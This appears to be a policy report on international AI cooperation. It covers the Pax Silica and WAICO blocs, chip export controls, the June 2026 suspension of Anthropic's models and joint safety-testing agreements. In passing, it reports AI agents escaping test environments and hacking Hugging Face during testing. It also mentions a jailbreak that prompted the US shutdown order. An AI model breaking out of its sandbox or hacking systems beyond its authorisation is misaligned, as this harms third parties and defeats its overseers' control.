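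These differences would damage a joint model more than a joint test. Countries building a model together have to agree on who pays, where the computers go and who may use the model in war, whereas countries running a joint test need to agree only on what to measure and when a developer has failed. In November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment while stressing that states could still supervise models differently. A testing club could accept such differences as long as all its members refused any model that had not been through the joint test.

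### What remains out of reach

A club cannot bind a state that has not joined. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed adviser at a meeting in Ottawa, who said that "nothing would happen" if Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. A coalition would get more attention than Carney alone, but it still could not stop a training run in Texas or an American or Chinese military project.

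A club can influence companies that want to sell to its members, although a rule on sales may apply too late to prevent harm. The signatories of the September call were alarmed by AI systems that had escaped test environments and broken into real ones. In July, for instance, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a repository for AI models, during testing. A test required before sale would not necessarily have prevented this, because the harm happened before there was a product to sell.

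Members could extend their conditions to what happens inside the laboratory. Many governments already set similar conditions for meat, which they import only from foreign slaughterhouses that meet their hygiene rules. The Paris commitment on shutting down models during training and internal use would be a natural first condition. Someone would have to check compliance, but most of the laboratories are in the United States, which could refuse to let foreign inspectors work there. If it did, the club would have to accept an American auditor's report or exclude the model.

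## What changes when blocs, rather than states, are the parties?

The United States leads a group of partners on AI called Pax Silica, and China leads another, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Journalists call both groups blocs, which makes it easy to confuse an agreement that forms a bloc with an agreement between blocs. States that form a bloc make commitments to each other. In an agreement between blocs, each group makes commitments to the other, as the EU's and ASEAN's members did on air transport. Pax Silica and WAICO are each based on agreements among their own members, and no agreement connects the two.

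### Pax Silica

According to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025 with six partners: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. VOA counted five partners. The non-binding declaration concerns the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres.

Ten more partners joined Pax Silica in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, put the total at 24 and note that Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. By August there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

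Only ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. None of the June entrants signed. The declaration calls protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and promises working groups. Tulsa Today lists five proposed groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure ports and hubs, and the security of AI systems. The declaration does not require signatories to restrict exports, share chips or test models.

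Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Anews. It is unclear whether they did. Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI* reports that Brussels had reservations about the vague definitions, the reference to "superintelligence" and the effect on its freedom to regulate. The signatories had not fully agreed on that term either, since a footnote in the declaration says that "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence" for some participants.

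Pax Silica has a little funding. In July the US State Department invited bids for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a system that certifies shipments of chips and minerals and speeds them through customs, starting with Panama's ports. If the system works, other members will get it too, which would give Pax Silica a modest club good.

### The organisation in Shanghai

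WAICO has a firmer legal basis. The agreement that 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026 creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

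SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which any state can join. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council may also admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO's main task is to help developing countries gain access to AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It also aims to match AI suppliers with countries that need AI, and to support the UN's work. Its functions include harmonising technical standards, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz reports that it covers only civilian uses of AI.

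Observers still know little about how WAICO will work or who will pay for it. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová describes it as mostly putting projects that China already runs with individual countries under one organisation. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 takes it more seriously, arguing that an organisation that trains officials and sets technical standards can gradually change what governments regard as normal practice. Both could be right, since a body with no binding rules can still have influence if its members adopt the software and standards it offers.

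### Can a country belong to both?

Kazakhstan has signed up to both the US and Chinese AI blocs. According to Associated Press' *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026), its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the news agency that "everyone is hedging". Kazakhstan can offer minerals and cheap electricity. It has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley", and its officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

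The United States objects to countries belonging to both Pax Silica and WAICO. When Pax Silica began, the State Department said that it was "not about isolating others" (The Tribune). By late October 2026 it said that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. It has not explained what counts as substantive engagement. Kazakhstan's president has offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana, according to the Kazakh newspaper Ak Zhaiyk, and hosting would almost certainly count. Associated Press still described Kazakhstan as a member of both groups.

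A group that bans dual membership may have to offer more to keep its members. Suppose a country gains 6 from the American group and 4 from the Chinese one. If Washington makes it choose, it leaves the Chinese group. But Beijing can then draw it out of the American group by raising its offer to 7, and Washington would have to offer more than 7 to keep it. Without the ban, the country could belong to both groups, and the original 6 would be enough to keep it in the American one. A ban therefore works best when the other side cannot match the benefit, as may be true of the most advanced chips, and it gives bargaining power to undecided countries when the other side can.

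Exclusivity is easier to justify when members share something that can leak. The United States has good reason to worry that a partner will pass restricted chips to China. But Kazakhstan's membership in WAICO does not determine whether a Kazakh company resells chips. A rule against resale, backed by inspections of the data centres, would address the problem directly.

Singapore will be a harder test than Kazakhstan. It helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, and it says it is considering joining WAICO. Qatar may be another hard test. The Kazakh site Profit.kz listed it as a WAICO signatory, but SESEC's list of WAICO members does not include it.

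### What lets a bloc sign as one party

A bloc needs legal competence, which is the authority to make a particular promise on its members' behalf. It also needs a way to reach a common position and enough control over its members to make them carry out the promise.

The UN convention against cybercrime requires a regional organisation that joins to declare which of the treaty's subjects fall within its competence, and to report any later change (Cyber Policy Portal). Other parties can then tell which duties the organisation will perform and which remain with its member states. For AI, the EU has wide authority over rules for selling models, because the AI Act already covers them. National security remains with the member states, and national authorities issue export licences, including the Dutch licences for chipmaking machines. The EU could therefore promise another bloc that developers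 will test models before selling them in Europe, but it could not promise by itself to share intelligence or to stop a shipment of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

This division of powers is probably one reason why Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed the Pax Silica Declaration alongside the EU. It also makes members harder to count, since the total of 25 includes both the EU and several of its member states. A critical-mass clause would have to avoid counting those states' compute twice.

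A bloc can also have fewer votes when it acts as one party. The EU has a single vote in the assembly of the Marrakesh Treaty on books for blind people because it joined on behalf of all its members, according to KEI's *Voting rights in treaties* (2024). In the WTO, where its member states also belong separately, the EU has as many votes as it has members. An AI treaty that decided anything by majority would have to choose between these arrangements, and the choice would matter to small countries outside the EU.

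Blocs take time to reach a common position. The EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, and the Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU conclude it. According to Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing. A negotiator who needs the consent of 27 governments also has little room to improvise. But a divided Europe has less to bargain with. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that a fragmented Europe suits the United States because it is easier to manage.

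The EU can make its members comply because the Commission can take a government to court and the court can fine it. Pax Silica has no such procedure. The United States can pressure its partners by withholding chips, but they have no equivalent way to pressure the United States. If Pax Silica promised China that its members would limit training runs, nothing in its texts would oblige the United States, its largest member, to comply.

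| Bloc | Legal competence | Common position | Control over members |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Broad on market rules for AI, but not on national security | Formal procedures, often slow | Court rulings and fines |
| Pax Silica | None, as each participant signs for itself | Shared aims on supply chains, but only ten of 25 signed in San Francisco | No group procedure, only American leverage over chips |
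| WAICO | A separate organisation, with no known power to commit its members | Access to AI for developing countries; detailed policies still to come | None known |

An agreement between Pax Silica and WAICO would therefore need almost every member's signature, much as ASEAN's states each signed the air agreement. Kazakhstan would be on both sides. In practice, the United States and China would negotiate the main terms, and their partners would decide whether to sign.

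### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

Governments once set strict arms limits for two blocs. On 19 November 1990, sixteen NATO members and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It gave each group the same ceilings for the area between the Atlantic and the Urals: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Each group divided its allowance among its members. Another rule limited any single state to roughly a third of the two groups' combined total, which mainly restricted the Soviet Union.

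The group ceilings suited the time because each alliance feared the other's combined strength. They also meant that NATO did not have to negotiate with Moscow over how many tanks individual members, such as Belgium, should have. But the talks succeeded mainly because the Soviet leadership had decided to cut its forces, not because of this structure. The same alliances had negotiated over troops in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without agreeing on anything, and then finished this treaty in about twenty months.

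The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, a year before the treaty began to apply, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. The treaty survived at first because eight successor states agreed in May 1992 to divide the Soviet allowance, with Russia taking 6,400 of the 13,150 tanks. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, and inspectors had checked the work on site.

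But the treaty still grouped states by the alliance they had belonged to in 1990. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia in 2004, yet their weapons continued to count towards the eastern ceiling. Those six countries could hold 6,850 tanks, so NATO's members were entitled to as many as 26,850, against Russia's 6,400, under a treaty meant to keep two alliances equal. NATO's armies had by then shrunk well below their limits, so the actual imbalance was smaller than the limits implied, but Russia had a real grievance. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004 with no limits, and the treaty had no clause allowing them to accede.

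The parties saw the problem early. In November 1999, thirty states signed an adapted treaty in Istanbul that replaced the group ceilings with national and territorial ones and allowed new states to join. NATO's members then refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had undertaken to do at the same summit. Russia regarded withdrawal and ratification as separate matters. It suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007 and left in November 2023, after which NATO's members suspended the treaty too. The adapted treaty improved on the original but never took effect, because its approval had become tied to the dispute over Russian troops.

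Limits on the compute of two AI blocs would meet these difficulties sooner, because membership is less clear than in 1990, when every signatory belonged to only one group. Kazakhstan's planned data centres, with up to 1 gigawatt of power according to Profit.kz, could count against the American group's ceiling, the Chinese group's, both or neither. If Singapore joined WAICO, negotiators would face the same question about a much more important technology hub. Limits on individual states would take longer to negotiate, but a state could change its alignment without disrupting those limits.

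### Would two blocs make a global agreement easier?

Lawrence Summers argued that a few large groups can negotiate trade more easily than many countries can. His argument depends on each group being able to speak for its members, which neither AI grouping can yet do. WAICO might still help poorer countries prepare a shared position on access to models, which few of them could develop alone. Blablová suspects that it will do more to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN.

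The two groups could also obstruct a wider agreement if their members stop wanting one. Separate technical standards could lead to this with the least public notice. If WAICO's members adopt one way of testing and documenting models and Pax Silica's members adopt another, companies and regulators will invest in both, and a common standard will become more expensive each year. Neither group has published such a standard, so governments still have time to coordinate.

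For now, the blocs are less divided than the rhetoric suggests. Kenya and South Africa, both founders of WAICO, signed the September call on frontier AI alongside Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, although a Chinese state newspaper called the San Francisco signatories an "exclusive small circle" (Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*). According to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), the G20's innovation ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement about emerging technologies on 2 September. It covered easy subjects such as innovation and workforce training. All 193 UN members also took part in a first dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July, and a second is due in New York in May 2027.

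These overlaps depend on countries being free to take part in more than one group. If Washington enforces its statement about trusted partners, Kazakhstan will have to give up one of its memberships, and Singapore will have to stay out of WAICO or leave Pax Silica. Fewer governments will then be able to carry proposals between the two sides. On present evidence, the blocs are therefore more likely to entrench the division than to simplify a global deal, mainly because of the exclusivity rule. The United States could lose little by dropping that rule if it instead held its partners to strict controls on reselling chips.

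## How can commitments on access to compute and models be designed?

A government can share AI capability with a partner by promising it chips, remote use of a data centre, or use of a finished model. Since January 2025 the United States has tried versions of all three, mostly through its own export rules, which it can change without asking the countries affected.

### What a supplier can take back

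| What the partner gets | Who can stop it | How fast | What the supplier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The exporting government, for later shipments only | Before the next shipment | Sales, deliveries and, with inspections, location, but not easily what the chips are computing |
| Remote use of a data centre | The operator, the government of the country it stands in, and the government that licensed the chips | Hours, if the operator cooperates | Who rents, how many chips and for how long |
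| Use of a model on its developer's servers | The developer and its government | Hours | Accounts, requests and answers, but not easily the user's nationality |

The risks of renting computing power depend largely on where the data centre is. If it is in the supplier's country, the supplier can cut the partner off and lose little more than the rent. If it is in the partner's country, the partner's government could seize the chips, much as Russia kept its leased aircraft. War can also end access even if neither government wants it to. In March 2026, strikes damaged two Amazon data-centre sites in the United Arab Emirates. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there.

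### From country quotas to separate permits

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy them with few limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy almost none. Every other country had a quota for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which its government could double by signing a security agreement with Washington. Data-centre companies that passed a security review could import chips outside the quota.

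Governments in the middle tier knew their quota and how to get a larger one. But the rule put ten EU members in the top tier and 17 in the middle, although goods move freely among all 27. Nvidia and other companies objected to it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, formally repealed it only eighteen months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since nobody ever enforced the rule, it gives no evidence on whether the offer of a larger quota would have persuaded many governments to sign.

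The Trump administration preferred separate deals. In May 2025 it reportedly agreed in outline to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company. The first approvals for Gulf companies were much smaller. Later that year the Commerce Department authorised the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The department attached security and reporting conditions but did not publish them in full.

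Approvals for chip exports are easier to trace than deliveries. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under earlier licences. Neither Gulf government seems to have published a total for chips that have arrived since.

In July 2026 the United States went much further for the UAE, moving the country onto its list of closest export-control partners and letting G42 and its cloud division, Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. Eight American companies got licence-free access for their Emirati data centres, while most other buyers there still need licences. The Commerce Department's reasons included the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026), but neither shows how well the UAE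 would guard the chips.

By the April deadline, G42 and Core42 must become American companies or get new approval. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know how the companies could satisfy it. The companies might only have to register in an American state, or they might have to sell a majority stake. This vagueness gives Washington leverage but leaves G42 unable to plan.

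The Gulf states also depend heavily on one manufacturer, Nvidia. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) described recent turmoil at the company as a threat to the region's plans.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but for several years it appeared that they could rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to close the rental route, which took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

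A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit equals the full power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. It applies to a single data centre or several that work as one pool. The rule appears to let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres, although 7,000 scattered chips would be much less useful for training one large model.

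The rule also covers chips that are already installed. An operator needs authorisation if it starts renting them to a restricted customer above the limit, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The bureau may not have the legal power to do all this. It used to advise companies that renting out computing was not an export, and it supported a bill to change the law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says that its rules have banned some of these arrangements since 2023. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese company that used more than half of a data centre's computing. Companies that read the old rule differently may therefore have broken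 it without knowing.

Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the bureau thinks buyers there might pass them on. About 40 countries already faced this requirement, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary can add more. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, subject to monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

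Singapore's inclusion is awkward because it helped found Pax Silica. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated 15 November, the day Singapore signed the group's San Francisco Declaration. Qatar signed it too, and eight days later the United States approved 300,000 chips for Qatar. Membership is evidently a poor guide to which countries get chips.

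Up to 200,000 of Qatar's chips will go into American-owned data centres in the country. KJZZ reported that on 20 November, three days before the approval, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. No such rule seems to have followed, but his government could turn the remark into policy at any time, which matters to a partner deciding whether to rely on an American data centre.

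These controls also give Washington less leverage over a country that can do without American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few while trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted, and only selected organisations could use it. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

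The order applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality. Many companies had also built AI models into internal tools that could automatically pass on requests from foreign staff. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

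The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might have let Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so other countries could not judge whether the order was justified.

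Britain's government lobbied for an exemption, according to Ingham's *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (2026). Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026) reports that Washington's answer was "zero chance". But the prime minister's spokesman denied that Britain had asked for an exemption, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026).

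At a G7 dinner in Evian, France, on 15 June, allied officials suggested to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that a limited number of "trusted partners" should get access to cutting-edge US AI models. These partners could be countries or companies, according to a diplomat cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The allies argued that better tools would strengthen their cyber-defences against common rivals, but the two sides reached no agreement, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*.

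Mythos 5 returned on 30 June for approved American government bodies and members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that secure important software. Fable 5 returned the next day with stronger safeguards, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* noted.

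No general scheme for trusted partners seems to have followed. Anthropic and the administration continued with Glasswing, which was due to admit 150 more organisations, and governments kept asking for access separately. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute. It relented in October after a British minister lobbied it (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*), so a close ally still depended on personal appeals four months after the G7 dinner.

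### Why the last delivery is the weak point

A supplier can try to keep some control over chips by releasing them in stages. Suppose it promises chips worth 20, 30 and 50, in that order, to a recipient that accepts a limit on training. The recipient would gain 30 by breaking the limit, but the supplier would then cancel any remaining deliveries.

| Time of breach | Chips already received | Chips forfeited | Net result of the breach |
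|---|---|---|---|
| After the first delivery | 20 | 80 | −50 |
| After the second | 50 | 50 | −20 |
| After the third | 100 | 0 | +30 |

The recipient has no reason to cheat until it has received everything, but after that it has nothing left to lose. Making the last delivery smaller does not change this. The problem can also spread backwards. In a deal with three deliveries, a supplier that expects a breach after the third may decide not to make it. A recipient that foresees this has nothing to lose after the second delivery, so it will cheat then, and a supplier that foresees that will stop after the first. If both sides keep reasoning this way, the deal will never start.

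Continuing cloud access gives the recipient a reason to comply even after the last chip delivery. Suppose the supplier adds remote computing worth 10 a year, with no end date, and the recipient considers the next four years. Even after receiving all the chips, the recipient would lose 40 by cheating and gain only 30. This works only if the supplier detects the breach quickly. If detection takes two years, the recipient loses only 20, which is less than it gains by cheating.

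But the recipient is now exposed to the supplier. Suppose a sudden cut-off would also disrupt the recipient's banks and hospitals, causing a further loss of 25. The supplier could threaten to cut off even a recipient that had kept every promise, and demand a concession worth up to 65 to leave the service on. If the supplier had to give a year's notice, and the recipient could find another provider in that time, the supplier could demand at most 30.

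Giving the same notice after a breach would be a mistake, because the recipient would keep its access for another year and lose 30, no more than it had gained by cheating. An agreement should therefore allow quick suspension for a breach but require long notice before access is cut off for any other reason.

The parties could also divide physical control of the data centres. American companies will run many of those in Qatar, so either government could interrupt the service, but each would lose something by doing so. This protects Qatar better than renting computers in Texas would, though the companies would still need American chips for every upgrade.

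### A non-proliferation agreement for chips

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chips already work a little like a subscription. Each generation becomes outdated quickly, and a developer must keep buying to stay at the frontier, so a supplier's threat to stop selling remains effective. This is a good argument about countries that want to stay competitive, but it applies less to a country that wants to train a single dangerous model on chips it already has.

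Belfield proposes a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's link between nuclear exports and inspections. A new International AI Agency would help set safeguards for frontier AI and monitor whether states followed them. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state that did not comply, but they could reassess that state later. Only a few supplier countries would have to take part at first: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

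He would introduce the agreement in four phases. Suppliers would first give each chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. They would then add random audits and a chain of custody, so that if a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible. In the third phase, manufacturers would build security features into the chips. In the fourth, after suppliers had learned to track chips, they would begin withholding them from states outside the system.

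One of the security features would check a chip's location. A verifier would send the chip a coded question and time the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip were 4,000 kilometres further away than its owner claims, the round trip would take about 40 milliseconds longer. Belfield mentions a delay of a few microseconds for a chip diverted from Europe to China, which is far too short. An owner could make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but could not make the answer arrive sooner than light could travel the distance.

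Belfield acknowledges several objections. His agreement would encourage smuggling and give states a reason to develop their own chips. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would divide countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not, and large importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent this division. China might see the agreement as hostile, but Belfield answers that existing controls already shut China out and that his agreement would offer it a way back in.

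He probably underestimated smuggling, which he described as relatively small. Epoch AI's later estimate suggests that smugglers supplied a large part of China's compute. This strengthens the case for his registry but weakens the threat to withhold chips.

Another difficulty is that the agreement would allow sales to a state that complied but would not require anyone to sell to it. A government could admit inspectors and still get no chips because the United States had allocated them to someone else or changed its mind. That government would have good reason to ask for guaranteed supply in return for complying, but nothing in US policy since May 2025 suggests that the United States would readily agree.

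### What the contract should settle

Officials can easily apply a rule that sets access by country at the border, but it treats careful and careless companies in Singapore alike. A rule that sets access by company is more precise, but each company has to negotiate separately, as G42 has found. An agreement could combine the two. A government would promise to allow inspections and prosecute smugglers, and companies in that country could then qualify for access under published criteria, which might include safety testing. Publishing the criteria would help outsiders judge whether a government is applying them fairly, which they cannot do with a secret threshold. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the EU's published legal powers to examine models with the classified threshold in the American scheme for early government access.

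Quotas need a unit that stays useful as chips improve. Qatar's 300,000 chips are six times the old middle-tier quota by number, and more than six times in computing power because newer chips are faster. A quota set in computing power has the opposite problem, since a fixed amount covers less and less of what a frontier model needs. The parties could instead promise each member a percentage of the suppliers' yearly output. A shortage would then reduce every member's supply in proportion, and negotiators would not have to revise the agreement for every new chip.

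A ban on reselling chips must also cover renting them, or companies will rent out the chips they cannot sell. Under the November rule, exporters must find out whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and the bureau assumes they do if the operator will not answer. Host governments could collect some of this information more easily. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If a site had imported 10,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 5,000, inspectors would know to check it.

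So far, the United States has given data centres 90 days' notice, G42 about nine months and users of Fable 5 none. Some cut-offs have to be immediate, for example if attackers are already using a model. Even then, an agreement could require the supplier to give its reasons in writing within days and to restore access on a fixed date unless it renewed the order. The agreement could also specify a weaker model that essential services would keep. This should be feasible, since Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the June shutdown.

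Appeals are harder, because the United States is unlikely to let an outside panel overrule it on national security. G42 can only ask the bureau that set its deadline to extend its status. The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls instead of having them "imposed". Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their services, but a lawsuit could last much longer than those customers could manage without the services. A joint review within 30 days would be weaker than a court but much quicker, and the United States might accept it.

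Suppliers have their own reason to accept such limits, because states value a benefit less if they might lose it whatever they do. In the earlier example of ten states, a benefit reserved for members had to be worth more than 7 to bring every state into the club. If it is worth 8, but states see a one-in-four chance of losing it whatever they do, they will value it at only 6, which is too little to bring them all in. The supplier would then have to offer nearly 11, a third more, to make the benefit worth 8 to them again.

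## How can commitments on safety testing be designed?

A government that gets access to a foreign AI model still has to judge whether the model is safe enough for its hospitals and banks. It can test the model itself or rely on another country's tests. A testing agreement can range from exchanging advice to letting foreign officials examine a model before its release.

| Commitment | What each side discloses | What it has to trust | Nearest example |
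|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange methods | How it designs, runs and scores tests | That the other side will not use the methods mainly to improve its own models | The US-China plan of November 2026 |
| Share results | Scores, model versions and test settings | That the results are honest and will stay confidential | The British-Canadian partnership of October 2026 |
| Run joint tests | Test questions, code and records of the model's answers | That the other side's staff are competent and careful | The exercises of the international network of institutes |
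| Accept each other's results | Enough about its procedures for the other side to check its work | That the other institute would report bad news about its own country's companies | Apparently none yet for AI models |
| Admit foreign testers | The model itself, sometimes without its safeguards | That the testers will not leak or misuse what they learn | British tests of American models |

Governments have adopted some deeper commitments before shallower ones. By 2024, British officials were testing unreleased American models, although neither government had agreed to accept the other's test results. The developers gave the officials access voluntarily, partly because they received expert advice in return.

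### Exchanging methods and sharing results

Exchanging testing methods is the easiest commitment for the United States and China because they can do it without revealing anything about a particular model. The exchange that Bessent announced in November is meant to cover testing before models are released, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported the same plan. Neither government appears to have said which practices it would share.

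They would also have to decide which institutions handle the exchange. China has no central body for AI safety, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out. Several agencies share supervision, some lack technical staff, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models. The main American testing body has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's.

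Sharing results requires more trust. In October 2026 Britain and Canada promised to share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

An institute often learns about a model under a confidentiality agreement with the model's developer, so it may need the developer's consent before sharing that information with a foreign partner. The partner must also promise not to pass the information on, as intelligence services already do under the third-party rule.

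### What the joint exercises found

The United States and Britain agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed non-binding agreements to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). The two institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model, and Scholefield and colleagues cite the report on that test.

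A wider group began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, DSIT, the British technology ministry, announced the group's present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

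For the network's first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that, on the same school mathematics problems, Singapore's first score for the model was 89.9 per cent and the American score was 96.4 per cent.

The testers compared their code and the model's answers line by line. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

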